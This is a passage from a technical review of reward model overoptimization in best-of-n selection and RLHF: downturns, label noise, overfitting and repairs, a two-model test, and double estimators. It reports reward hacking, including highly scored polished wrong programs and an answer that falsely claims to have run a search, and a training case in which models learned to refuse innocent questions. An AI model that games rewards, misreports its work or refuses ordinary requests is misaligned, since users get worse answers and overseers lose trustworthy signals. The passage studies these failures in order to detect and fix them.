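Gui and colleagues prove the general version for true values that lie within a fixed range. When the errors are independent of true value, the winner's true value keeps rising towards the top of the range if the errors are normal, levels off above the average if they are Laplace, and eventually returns to the average of a random draw if they are heavy-tailed. If the errors are normal but vary in size with true value, the winner's true value tends towards the level at which the errors are largest. If that level is low, a long enough search does worse than choosing at random.

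The last case can arise with ordinary distributions if scores vary more for bad responses than for good ones. This is plausible because an answer can usually be wrong in many more ways than it can be right.

### Simulated scores and checked answers

Gui and colleagues first tested the theory on simulated scores. They combined three distributions of true value, nine kinds of error and six levels of correlation between score and true value, and searched up to 512 candidates in each of the 162 cases. In the 54 main cases, true values were spread evenly over a fixed range. The selected candidate's true value never fell in these cases when errors were normal or Laplace. Under the four heaviest-tailed error distributions, it peaked and then fell at every level of correlation. A higher correlation delayed the fall and made it smaller. For the heaviest tails, the peak came at 12 candidates when the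 correlation was 0.5 and at 32 when it was 0.95. With the lightest-tailed Student distribution, true value was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall.

In another 12 cases, the errors were normally distributed, but their size depended on the response's true value. Results kept improving in all six cases where good responses had the largest errors. In four of the six cases where bad responses had the largest errors, results eventually declined, and the worst case ended below random choice. In one of those four, the score still ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so good accuracy on ordinary pairs does not rule out a decline.

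They then tested real answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, wrote 256 answers to each of the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500 and 1,319 school-level problems from GSM8K. Four reward models scored every answer. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, as they normally would, no downturn was large enough to distinguish from chance.

One clear downturn appeared when Tulu-3 8B, one of the four models, scored the MATH-500 answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at four candidates and was 6 percentage points lower at 256, with a 95% interval of 3 to 9 points. The top 1% of answers by score were right 3 points less often than the average answer, whereas with the questions included they were right 5 points more often. The missing question does not fully explain the downturn, because it was no longer distinguishable from chance when the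 researchers kept the usual format and replaced the question with the words "[Question omitted]". When the downturn appeared, the answer had taken the place of the user's message, and this unfamiliar format may have caused much of the drop in accuracy.

### How common downturns are

Gui and colleagues also examined PPE, a public collection of answers to questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following. It has 32 answers per prompt from four language models, all from 2024. In 59 of the 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on the programming task, MBPP+.

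Accuracy rose and then clearly fell in only one of the six cases. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, it peaked at two candidates and was 6 points lower at 32. In three other cases, selection was harmful from the start, and in two of these the highest-scored of 32 programs was correct about 17 points less often than a random one. Counting only downturns would miss these cases because true value never rises. The highly scored wrong programs tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often included an explanation outside the code.

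The result also depended on which language model had written the programs. Among programs by Llama 3 8B, those that Eurus scored highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than average, but among programs by Claude 3 Haiku, they were correct 13 percentage points less often than average. A reward model that passes a check on one language model's responses may therefore fail on another's.

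To see whether a developer could have caught these failures in advance, Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each combination into halves. On one half, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers with the average accuracy. If the top four were worse, they capped the search at the number of candidates that had worked best on that half, then measured the gain on the other half. In the six programming cases, the cap raised accuracy by 9 points on average. The tail statistic predicted very well where a cap would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy did about as well. The spread of the highest scores, which a developer can calculate without knowing which answers are right, did not help predict this.

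Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, examined much longer searches, using six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. In 71% of cases, right answers had a higher average score but wrong answers had a greater spread. If the scores were normally distributed, accuracy in all of these cases would eventually fall as more answers were sampled.

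Yet average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 candidates for all four reward models whose full results they tabulate. With the best of these, it rose from 33% at 32 candidates to 39% at 8,192. Part of the explanation is that the turn can lie very far out. For normal scores, Yano and colleagues estimate that the best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at about

$$n^{*} = e^{k^2/2}$$

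candidates, where $k$ is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the difference between their standard deviations. Suppose right answers score 2 higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 2, the crossover comes at about seven candidates. If it is 1.5, it comes at about 3,000, and if it is 1.1, no computer could ever generate enough candidates to reach it. Many of the real score distributions also failed a test of normality, so the 71% is not an estimate of how often accuracy really falls.

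The rising average also hid some severe failures. On the problems that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, the same reward model's accuracy fell from 16% to 5%. They chose these problems because selection goes wrong on them, so the size of the fall doesn't show how common such failures are. But it does show that a larger search can help most users while reliably giving others worse answers.

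The clearest evidence that downturns can be large comes from Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They used OASST, an older reward model, to choose among answers by the small language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table compares the highest accuracy at any search size with the accuracy at 512 candidates:

| Task | Highest accuracy | Accuracy at 512 candidates |
|---|---|---|
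| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Yu and colleagues blame atypical responses, much as Gao and colleagues did, but they have more direct evidence because penalizing those responses removed most of the fall in performance on GSM8K. Performance on that task also rose and then fell with two newer reward models. One of them, a Skywork model with about 1 billion parameters, was among the four that Gui and colleagues tested on GSM8K without finding a clear downturn. The two results are compatible because the answers came from different language models and Yu and colleagues selected from up to twice as many.

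Downturns therefore seem uncommon when a competent reward model scores the kind of response it was built for and the results are averaged over many prompts. They are much more likely with weak reward models, unfamiliar formats and certain pairings of language model and task. A developer cannot tell which case applies from general statistics, but can with a fairly simple test.

### Plotting true value against rank

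The test requires prompts for which someone can establish the true value of each response by checking answers, running code or asking a panel of readers. For each prompt, the developer generates K responses with the language model that will be used in practice, scores them and sorts them by score. Responses with the same score are each assigned the average true value of their tied group. The developer then averages the true values at each rank over all the prompts to estimate the curve $Q$.

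The same pool gives the value of best-of-n for every n up to K, with no need to draw new samples. If rank 1 is the lowest score, the response at rank $j$ wins in a share

$$\binom{j-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{K}{n}$$

of all the possible sets of n. In a pool of four, for example, there are six possible pairs. The top response wins three of them, the second two, the third one and the lowest none. Multiplying these shares by the average true values at each rank and adding up the results gives the value of best-of-2.

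If the rank curve rises all the way to the top, a larger search is worthwhile, at least up to K. If it levels off, more candidates add computation without improving the selected response. If it falls at the top, the developer should look for the n at which best-of-n value peaks. If the highest-ranked responses are worse than average, even a small search may do harm.

The peak of a measured curve is the highest of several noisy estimates, so the optimizer's curse applies to it too, and the drop from the peak to the end will tend to look too large. Gui and colleagues allowed for this by widening their intervals to cover every search size they compared. They also tested each cap on prompts they had not used to choose it. The developer should repeat the plot for each language model and type of task, because an average across them can hide opposite results.

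A plot against rank cannot reveal inflation, because doubling every score, or adding 10 to each, leaves the ranks unchanged. To measure inflation, the developer has to put scores and true values on the same scale and compare the winner's average score with its average true value. In the running example, this comparison would show a gap of 1.25, while the rank plot would keep rising through the top rank.

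We can't tell from either measurement what would happen in a search larger than the pool. Gui and colleagues prove that for any curve measured up to K candidates, there is another that is almost identical up to K but later returns to the average. Suppose one response in 10,000 has a fault that makes it worthless but gives it the highest score. In a search of 256 candidates, such a response would be selected on only 2.5% of prompts, and the loss would be easy to miss among the gains from selection. In a search of 10,000, it would be selected on 63%. Reinforcement learning can go further because, as Wahi notes, changing a model's parameters can make it frequently produce responses that the original model almost never would.

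## Finding and repairing a reward model that has fitted noise

Developers can check a reward model for overfitting before anyone uses it to choose a response. They need comparisons that the model did not train on, or a second model trained on different comparisons. Repairs for overfitting also come earlier than those for the optimizer's curse, because they change how the model learns to score responses.

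### How one comparison can mislead the model

In the three-response example from Zhu and colleagues, raters compare response 1, the only good one, 1,000 times with response 2 but only once with response 3. Luck mostly cancels out over the 1,000 comparisons. Response 1 wins about 731 of them, and the score difference that best fits this result is $\ln(731/269)$, or 1.00, which is the true difference. Another 1,000 comparisons would usually give an estimate between 0.86 and 1.14.

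Suppose the single comparison goes the wrong way, as it does 27% of the time, and let $d$ be response 3's lead over response 1. The loss on this comparison is $\ln(1 + e^{-d})$, so minimizing it, which is also called maximum likelihood estimation, puts response 3 infinitely far ahead. Meanwhile, the predictions for new comparisons of the same two responses get worse and worse:

| Lead of response 3 over response 1 | Loss on the training comparison | Average loss on new comparisons |
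|---|---|---|
| −1 (the truth) | 1.31 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 3.66 |

With more responses, such an accident becomes almost certain. If raters compare each of ten worthless responses with response 1 once, there is a 96% chance that at least one wins and gets an infinite lead, in which case selection returns a worthless response.

The overfitting comes from too few comparisons of some pairs. Zhu and colleagues note that if every pair keeps a fixed share of the data, the maximum likelihood scores approach the true values as the data grow. But they prove that for any dataset size above 500 comparisons, there is a three-response problem on which maximum likelihood fails at least 9% of the time. In that problem, one rarely compared pair appears exactly once in about 36% of datasets, and the result is wrong in about 27% of those.

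### Signs of overfitting

The clearest sign, shown in the table, is that the loss falls on the training comparisons but rises on new ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports this after more than one epoch (a full pass through the training data). *Command A* (2025), on a language model for businesses, describes a "catastrophic collapse" in reward models' performance when they are trained for a second epoch.

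Accuracy on new comparisons may also fall, though it is less sensitive than the loss. It changes only when the order of two scores changes, while the loss also rises when the model becomes overconfident. Tripling every score, for example, would leave accuracy the same but increase the loss on each misranked pair. The new comparisons should come from the same source as the training data. Otherwise, accuracy may drop only because the new raters have different preferences.

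A third sign is that a response's score changes when developers retrain the model on another sample. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, ran a similar test on two sets of human comparisons. They trained the same model on 25 random subsets, with each comparison left out of five. For each comparison, they measured how much more probability the recorded choice got from models trained on that comparison than from models that weren't. They deliberately trained for three epochs, although the loss and accuracy on held-out data were best after one.

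The models predicted most comparisons well whether or not they had trained on them. In one of the datasets, PRISM, the models often had to memorize comparisons in which the rater had chosen a very short answer or a refusal, because they had learned that longer and more compliant answers usually win. Any two subsets shared most of their comparisons, so models trained on entirely separate samples would probably have differed more.

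None of these checks involves picking a best response, so the optimizer's curse cannot produce the signs.

### What held-out accuracy can miss

Overfitting can make the selected response much worse while barely lowering average accuracy. In the three-response example, suppose the test comparisons have the same mix as the training data, so only one in 1,001 involves response 3. Ranking response 3 above response 1 then lowers accuracy by less than 0.05 percentage points, but selection returns a response worth 0 instead of 1. Average accuracy can also miss large differences between real reward models, as with Eisenstein and colleagues' models, which were almost equally accurate but often chose different summaries.

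Mistakes in the test labels also make differences harder to detect. If raters record the wrong choice in 20% of test comparisons, a true difference of 5 percentage points between two models appears as only 3.

Held-out comparisons may also allow the same shortcuts as the training data. The responses in PRISM came from 21 language models, and Verhoeven and colleagues found that the reward models had learned to favor the styles of particular language models. This helps on test comparisons from PRISM but may not elsewhere. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing on language models or groups of users that are absent from the training data.

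It is unclear how well held-out loss predicts how a reward model will perform under selection. Gao and colleagues expected two reward models with equal loss to be equally robust, regardless of their size or amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), however, the small reward model with the highest loss showed no downturn, while some with lower losses did.

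Two other studies show the limits of ranking accuracy in training. *ECHO* (2026) covers language models trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Across 17 training runs, the models that ranked held-out responses more accurately tended to write answers that a public reward model scored lower. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can make reinforcement learning arbitrarily slow if its scores are too close together. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking.

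### More passes or more comparisons

Gao and colleagues trained for four epochs on 2,000 comparisons to test whether reward models with little data just needed more training steps. The held-out loss was 0.684, compared with 0.686 after one epoch and 0.693 for guessing. The true value of the selected responses did not change. One epoch on 8,000 comparisons took the same number of steps but reduced the loss to 0.655 and gave clearly better responses.

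Extra epochs neither helped nor harmed the models of Gao's team, whereas those of Zhu and colleagues began to overfit after one or two. The labels probably explain the difference. Gao's team used labels without random inconsistency, so repeating a comparison could not teach a model that the worse response was better. Zhu's team drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so many labels favored the worse response, and each further epoch fitted those wrong labels more closely. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* supports this explanation, since without label noise the held-out loss changed little over five epochs.

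But the two experiments differ in other ways. The models trained on 2,000 comparisons had barely learned anything, so four epochs may have been too few for them to memorize much. Zhu's team also saw the overfitting in the loss, which can rise just because a model becomes overconfident, even if the same response still scores highest. Fitting noise may not always reduce accuracy either. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports no significant fall in held-out accuracy even after five epochs.

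A better test would be to train the same model for several epochs on the same pairs, once with noisy labels and once with clean ones. Aouad and colleagues had both sets of labels but trained for only one epoch.

### Relabeling rare comparisons

The most direct repair for the three-response example is to ask more people to compare responses 1 and 3. The chance that a majority prefers the wrong one falls from 27% with one rater to 12% with five and 5% with eleven. Another 1,000 comparisons of responses 1 and 2 would not help.

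Having several people label each comparison reduces only random error. If most people wrongly prefer a confident answer to a correct one, adding raters won't correct the mistake.

Noise slows learning but doesn't necessarily limit how much can be learned. Aouad and colleagues prove this in a simplified model where each response in a group is compared once with every other and scored by its share of wins. As the group grows, the noise in each response's score averages out, and the response with the most wins becomes almost as good as the best one.

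### Stopping early and limiting the scores

Training changes the scores in small steps, and the first steps depend mostly on the well-tested responses. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all scores start equal, the first step moves each score in proportion to the response's wins minus its losses. When the single comparison goes wrong, that difference is about +461 for response 1, −462 for response 2 and +1 for response 3, so response 1 correctly ranks first after one step.

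With further training, response 3 overtakes response 1, but this takes about 100 times as long as learning most of the difference between responses 1 and 2. A developer who stops anywhere in between gets the right winner. However, good responses with few comparisons then score too low. One that won both of its comparisons starts with +2, while a mediocre one that won 520 out of 1,000 starts with +40.

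Developers either train for one epoch or stop when the held-out loss is lowest. Because of the optimizer's curse, the lowest of several measured losses tends to underestimate the true loss, so developers who choose a stopping point this way need a separate test set to measure the final loss. Even one epoch may repeat the same response several times. In the InstructGPT data, raters ranked up to nine responses to a prompt, so a single response could appear in eight comparisons.

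Regularization discourages extreme scores throughout training. For example, we can add half the sum of the squared scores to the total loss over all 1,001 comparisons. Response 1 then scores 0.27, response 2 scores −0.73 and response 3 scores 0.45. The well-measured difference between responses 1 and 2 hardly changes, but response 3's lead over response 1 shrinks from infinity to 0.18.

Response 3 still has the highest score, so best-of-n would choose it. The repair makes more difference in reinforcement learning. With an infinite lead, ideal training would give response 3 all the probability, however strong the KL penalty. With a lead of 0.18 and a penalty weight of 0.5, response 3 would be only about 1.4 times as probable as response 1 if the two started out equally probable.

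Label smoothing makes every label slightly uncertain, for instance by treating each recorded choice as 90% likely to be right. Response 3's best-fitting lead is then $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or 2.20, so it is again finite, but response 3 stays ahead. Smoothing also cuts the well-measured difference between responses 1 and 2 from 1.00 to 0.78, because it applies equally to common and rare comparisons.

### Pessimism and iterative data smoothing

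Neither repair takes account of how little we know about response 3. Pessimistic maximum likelihood does so by subtracting a margin of uncertainty from each score:

$$\hat{s}_{\text{pess}}(a) = \hat{s}(a) - \frac{\lambda_a}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the total number of comparisons, and $\lambda_a$, which depends on how often raters compared each pair, is larger for responses with few comparisons. Given enough data, the method is sure to find a good response if the best response appears often enough and the scores cannot exceed a fixed limit. The second condition fails in the three-response example, where an infinite score remains infinite after subtracting a finite margin. In simulations with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 responses, Zhu and colleagues found that pessimism did not prevent overfitting or a downturn. The margin is also hard to calculate for a neural network.

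They therefore proposed iterative data smoothing, which changes the labels as training goes on. Let $y_t$ be the label for a comparison of responses $a$ and $b$ after $t$ rounds, starting at 1 if the rater preferred $a$ and 0 otherwise. Each round first updates the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss $L$ on the current labels, and then moves each label towards the model's own prediction:

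$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla L(\theta_t; y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,y_t + \beta\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_a - s_b)}}$$

$\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the speeds of the two updates. A pair with many comparisons strongly affects the scores, so the model learns the difference before the labels have changed much. A rare pair barely affects them, so its label moves toward 0.5 before the model has learned the preference. If $\beta = 0.7$, as in the neural-network experiments, and the model still scores the two responses equally, a label of 1 falls to 0.65 after one round, 0.55 after two and 0.51 after three, when it has almost no influence.

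If the rounds continued forever, however, every label would approach 0.5 and all the scores would become equal. Iterative data smoothing therefore also depends on stopping in time, although the period in which it works can be long. A second version of the method gives less weight to uncertain comparisons instead of changing their labels. In theory it can converge to the true differences, but in preliminary experiments it performed worse and still overfitted.

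The main test used prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness and reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. A reward model with 6 billion parameters provided both the noisy labels and the rewards treated as true. The test loss began to rise after one or two epochs of ordinary training, but with iterative data smoothing it kept falling until it levelled off.

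Zhu and colleagues then trained a small language model by reinforcement learning against the best version of each reward model. With the ordinary reward models, true value began to decline within a few thousand steps, but with the others it kept rising. On a second dataset, of Reddit summaries, the reward models differed only slightly in loss and accuracy, but the language models trained against them still differed substantially in true value.

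These results are promising but don't show how much of the benefit came from changing the labels, because the researchers also restored the best saved version of the model after each epoch, which by itself limits the damage from overfitting. The theory considers pairs that raters compared many times, whereas in most real datasets each pair appears once. A comparison in such a dataset counts as common only if the model treats many others as similar to it.

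### Correcting or removing wrong labels

Some labels reflect ordinary disagreement among raters, but others are mistakes. Suppose raters click the wrong response 20% of the time. Response 1 then wins about 64% of its comparisons with response 2 instead of 73%, and the estimated difference between them falls from 1.00 to 0.57. Collecting more comparisons would not correct this estimate, so the error is systematic. The mistakes also add chance variation, which a model can overfit.

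One correction deals with the systematic part. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the same formula works for reward models. If $\epsilon$ is the share of mistaken labels, $L_{\text{rec}}$ the loss for the recorded choice and $L_{\text{opp}}$ the loss for the opposite choice, the corrected loss is

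$$L_{\text{corr}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L_{\text{rec}} - \epsilon\,L_{\text{opp}}}{1 - 2\epsilon}.$$

The average of this over the mistakes equals the loss on correct labels. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the labels contain no information and the formula doesn't work. The guide puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%.

The correction does not prevent overfitting and can make it worse. For a pair with only one comparison, the ordinary loss flattens as the winner's lead grows, so training pushes the two scores apart less and less. The corrected loss keeps falling at a steady rate, so training continues to push them apart indefinitely.

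*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) considers a different solution, which is to use loss functions whose values for the two possible choices add up to a constant $C$. If a share $\epsilon$ of labels is wrong, the expected loss is $(1-2\epsilon)L + \epsilon C$, where $L$ is the loss on the correct label. The scores that minimize it are the same as they would be if every label were correct, and finding them does not require knowing $\epsilon$.

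Both arguments and most tests assume that mistakes are equally common in all comparisons. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes flipping a random share of the labels as the standard procedure. But according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), real raters disagree more about complicated or ambiguous prompts, and learning from such data is still an open problem.

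Reward models tolerate purely random noise fairly well. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half the training labels with random ones reduced accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 84% to 76%. A random label is right about half the time, so only about a quarter of the labels were wrong. Those errors had no pattern, which made them easier to average out than errors that all favor the same kind of response.

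The broadest comparison of ways to clean real data comes from Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*. They tested 13 methods on four datasets, mainly by training the language model Llama3-8B with DPO. The most consistent method used six public reward models and removed a comparison if most of them disagreed with its label. The table gives the average score of the resulting language model's answers, as judged by another reward model. The last column is for DPO with the corrected loss:

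| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect comparisons removed | Suspect labels flipped | Corrected loss, no cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 4.24 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 3.66 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 4.90 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.81 |

Removing the suspect comparisons helped on every dataset, while flipping their labels often did harm. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspect comparisons from HelpSteer2, they found many poor prompts, such as a greeting alone or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Neither ranking of the answers is right for such prompts. The corrected loss did worse than ordinary DPO on all four datasets, though it might have done better with other settings.

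The judge may favor some of the same kinds of answers as the six models, which would make Yeh and Li's method look better than it is. But GPT-4o, a separate judge, also rated the answers after this cleaning as at least as good in 65% to 77% of cases. Yeh and Li also conclude that methods that need a fixed share of data to remove work best at 20% to 30%. This is less convincing, because on UltraFeedback one of the two methods they tested lowered the average score at every share they tried.

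Cleaning labels with existing reward models could also reinforce the biases those models share. If they all favor long answers, they will tend to reject labels from raters who sensibly chose a short answer. The new model would then have less noise to fit but a larger systematic error.

### What a repair is worth

Suppose the errors in the running example all come from fitted noise, and a repair cuts their variance from 1 to 0.25. By the earlier formula, the winning letter's true value rises from 1.25 to 1.58, and the expected disappointment drops from 1.25 to 0.39.

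The repair gives the user a better letter and a more accurate score. Without it, the system would have to draft about 48 letters instead of 16 to reach a true value of 1.58, and the winner's score would be 1.58 too high. After the repair, eight drafts are enough to match what 16 achieved before.

If half of the original error variance is systematic, even a perfect repair of the overfitting leaves an error variance of 0.5. The winner is then worth 1.44 on average, and its score is at least 0.72 too high.

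## Separating the two failures with independent scores

Asking people to judge the winning letter would show that its score of 2.50 is 1.25 too high, but not how much of the excess is model-specific rather than systematic error. Developers can tell the two apart by training a second reward model in the same way on different comparisons, because it will have the same systematic errors as the first but different model-specific ones.

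### The two-model test

1. Divide the training comparisons into two random halves and train a reward model on each, with the same method and settings. Call the models A and B.
2. For each of a few hundred new prompts, generate n candidates and pick the one with the highest score from A.
3. Score that candidate with B, which played no part in the choice.
4. Ask people to judge it.
5. Pick one of the n candidates at random, and get its score from A, its score from B and people's judgment of it.
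6. Put all the results on one scale and compare them.

All the comparisons for a prompt should go into the same half. One misjudged response can affect several of them, as in the InstructGPT data, and splitting those comparisons between the halves would expose both models to the same error.

Subtracting the random candidate's score from the chosen candidate's score, separately for A, B and people, gives all three a common zero and removes the arbitrary constant that each reward model has for each prompt. (Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this constant during training by adding a small penalty that keeps the two scores in each comparison centered on zero.) The random candidate also prevents a constant difference between A and B from being mistaken for an effect of selection. If B scored every letter 0.75 lower than A, random letters would show the same gap as chosen ones.

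The simplest unit is the log-odds of the Bradley–Terry formula, which both models already use. People's choices can be converted to log-odds too, but only if enough people compare each pair of letters. Pooling the votes from all prompts before converting them gives too low a figure. Suppose the chosen letter is no better than the random one on half of the prompts and better by 2.5 on the rest. The average difference is 1.25, but people prefer the chosen letter 71% of the time overall, which converts to a difference of only 0.9.

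### The running example, split in two

Suppose that 0.6 of the error variance in the running example is model-specific and 0.4 is systematic. With $c$ for the systematic error and $e$ for the model-specific error, the two models' scores for a letter worth $v$ are

$$s^A = v + c + e^A, \qquad s^B = v + c + e^B.$$

The test would then give these averages:

| | Letter chosen with A | Random letter |
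|---|---|---|
| Score from A | 2.50 | 0 |
| Score from B | 1.75 | 0 |
| Value according to people | 1.25 | 0 |

On average, A scores the chosen letter 0.75 higher than B does. Both scores contain the same $v$ and $c$, and B's own error $e^B$ averages zero because it had no influence on the choice. The difference is therefore the average $e^A$ of the chosen letters, which is the model-specific error that selection picked out. B scores the chosen letter 0.50 higher than people do, and this is the systematic error that selection picked out. Using B's score instead of A's removes 0.75 of the inflation and leaves 0.50.

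These figures follow from the variances. When the components of a score are independent and normal, each component's average share of the winning score is proportional to its variance. A's scores have a variance of 2, of which 1 comes from true value, 0.4 from systematic error and 0.6 from model-specific error. The winning score of 2.50 therefore consists, on average, of 1.25 from true value, 0.50 from systematic error and 0.75 from model-specific error.

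A developer can also predict B's score for A's winner before selecting anything. On random letters, the correlation between A and B is 1.4/2, or 0.7, so B's score for A's winner should be about 0.7 × 2.50 = 1.75. If the score is much lower, the errors are probably not normally distributed, and a few very large ones might be determining the winner.

We can also use the halves to measure overfitting without selection. A wasn't trained on B's comparisons, so its average loss on them, minus its average loss on its own half, shows how far A has fitted accidents in its training data. This difference is in units of loss, so we can't subtract it from a score. It can also be small while A minus B is large, if the accidents are as rare as the one in Zhu and colleagues' three-response example.

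Rescaling all the results to the same spread would hide the systematic error that the test is meant to detect. In the example, scores have a standard deviation of 1.41 and true values have one of 1. Dividing each result by its own standard deviation would reduce A's score to 1.77 and B's to 1.24 but leave people's 1.25 unchanged, so B's score would almost match people's.

### How much data the test needs

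B's score for any single letter is not very informative, because its model-specific error has a standard deviation of 0.77, about as large as the inflation the developer wants to measure. Over 400 prompts, though, the standard error of the average difference between A's and B's scores would be only about 0.05. The developer can then swap the two models' roles and get a second estimate from the same prompts.

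Each model is trained on only half of the comparisons, so both are noisier than a model trained on all of them. After running the test with A and B, a sensible developer would train a new model on all the comparisons. If doubling the data halves the model-specific variance to 0.3, the new model's winner scores 2.30 on average and is worth 1.35. Model-specific error now contributes about 0.41 to the score and systematic error 0.54. The systematic part is slightly larger than before because, with less noise, systematic error makes up a larger share of the variance in scores.

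### Experiments with split data

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran much of this test in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half and trained a "train" reward model on one half and a "test" reward model on the other. They then used reinforcement learning to train language models against the train model and tracked the scores from both reward models. The models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, all the language models trained against the largest reward model, and in another, each trained against a reward model of its own size.

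In every case, the two scores agreed closely early in training and later diverged, with the test model giving the lower score. Larger reward models were more robust. Language models trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the largest test model. Bai and colleagues suspected that the reward models had seen too few comparisons between very good responses, so they proposed collecting new comparisons of the trained language model's own outputs and retraining on the old and new comparisons together.

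The gap they measured is A minus B, so it leaves out any error both models share, and they warn that the models' failures may be correlated. They say that having people compare snapshots of the language model is a more rigorous check, but slow and expensive. Eisenstein and colleagues add that both reward models had the same pretraining data, so the gap may understate the problem.

One example in the paper shows the kind of error a second model can miss. The better of two answers admitted to not knowing and suggested a Google search. The worse one claimed to have done the search and gave a fluent explanation of the American electoral system that contained subtle mistakes. The paper's reward models strongly preferred the worse answer. They had trained only on answers written by language models, but people wrote this one.

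Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, ran the best-of-n version of this test. They trained A and B on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, used A to choose from up to 256 responses to each of 100 prompts, and scored the choices with B. With ordinary reward models, the gap between A and B widened as the number of candidates grew, and swapping the models' roles made no difference. A and B agreed especially poorly when trained on smaller sets, the smallest of which had 100 comparisons.

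The gap was much smaller for a simpler kind of reward model. In this kind, a language model rates each response on 13 features, such as factuality and readability, and training fits only 14 weights to the comparisons, one for each feature and one for length. So few weights leave little room for fitting noise. But a small gap doesn't prove that a model is good, because a model that scored every response by its length would have no gap at all.

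Go and colleagues therefore also compared the response each model scored highest out of 16 with one picked at random from the same 16, using the language model Claude as the judge instead of humans. On one dataset, the ordinary reward model's choice won 59% of the time. The simpler model's choice won 74% of the time when it used the same underlying language model and 81% when GPT-3.5 rated the features. On the other dataset, the ordinary model's choice won 56% of the time and the simpler model's won 58% with the same language model, which is too close to tell apart, and 67% with GPT-3.5. So closer agreement between A and B went with better choices on one dataset, but not clearly on the other.

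Systematic errors can come from the comparisons themselves. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined superficial features of responses, such as verbosity. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models favored what people slightly disliked. It traced this to patterns in widely used training data. A random split puts the same patterns in both halves, so B would share A's mistake, and only people's judgments would reveal it.

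An unrelated reward model may catch such mistakes. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), language models trained with a lot of weight on harmlessness learned to refuse innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a separate one penalized them. An unrelated reward model is therefore worth including, but it shouldn't replace B, because if B differs from A in its data or method, A minus B mixes the two kinds of error.

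### Selecting with one estimate and valuing with another

The third step of the test uses what *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) calls the double estimator, in which one estimate selects an option and an independent estimate gives its value. The paper studies Q-learning, an algorithm that learns by trial and error what each action is worth. After each action, the algorithm updates that action's value using the reward received and the highest estimated value among the next available actions. That highest estimate tends to be too high, and each update passes the overestimate on to earlier actions.

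Van Hasselt tested this on roulette with 170 possible bets, almost all of which lose about 5 cents per dollar on average, plus the option of walking away. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning with one common setting valued the bets at more than $22 each. *Double Q-learning* keeps two sets of values learned from separate experiences, picks the best next action with one set, and takes that action's value from the other. Its estimates approached the right values much faster.

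*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post about Smith and Winkler's paper, gives a short proof that the second estimate is unbiased for the option selected. Let $w$ be the option that scores highest with A. B's errors are independent of A's, so learning that A's highest score went to option $i$ tells us nothing about B's error on it. If B is unbiased for every option, then

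$$E[s^B_w - v_w] = \sum_i P(w = i)\,E[s^B_i - v_i] = 0.$$

In the earlier example of two letters worth 0, the winning grade averages 0.5, but a new reader's grade for the winning letter averages 0.

The second estimate can still understate the value of the *best* option, because the selected option is not always the best one. In Smith and Winkler's example with three options worth −1, 0 and 1, an independent estimate of the selected option averages 0.68, which matches that option's average true value but is 0.32 below the value of the best option. The original winning estimate is on average only 0.22 above the best option's value, so it is closer to the best available value despite its bias.

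Van Hasselt (2013) proves in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that this can happen with every version of cross-validation, which repeatedly splits data into parts for choosing and parts for valuing. For normal estimates and many others, no method is unbiased for the best value in all cases. To see why, suppose one option is worth 0 and another is worth $x$. The best value is 0 when $x$ is negative and $x$ when $x$ is positive, so its graph has a sharp corner at 0. The average result of any reasonable method changes smoothly with $x$, so it can't equal the best value for every $x$.

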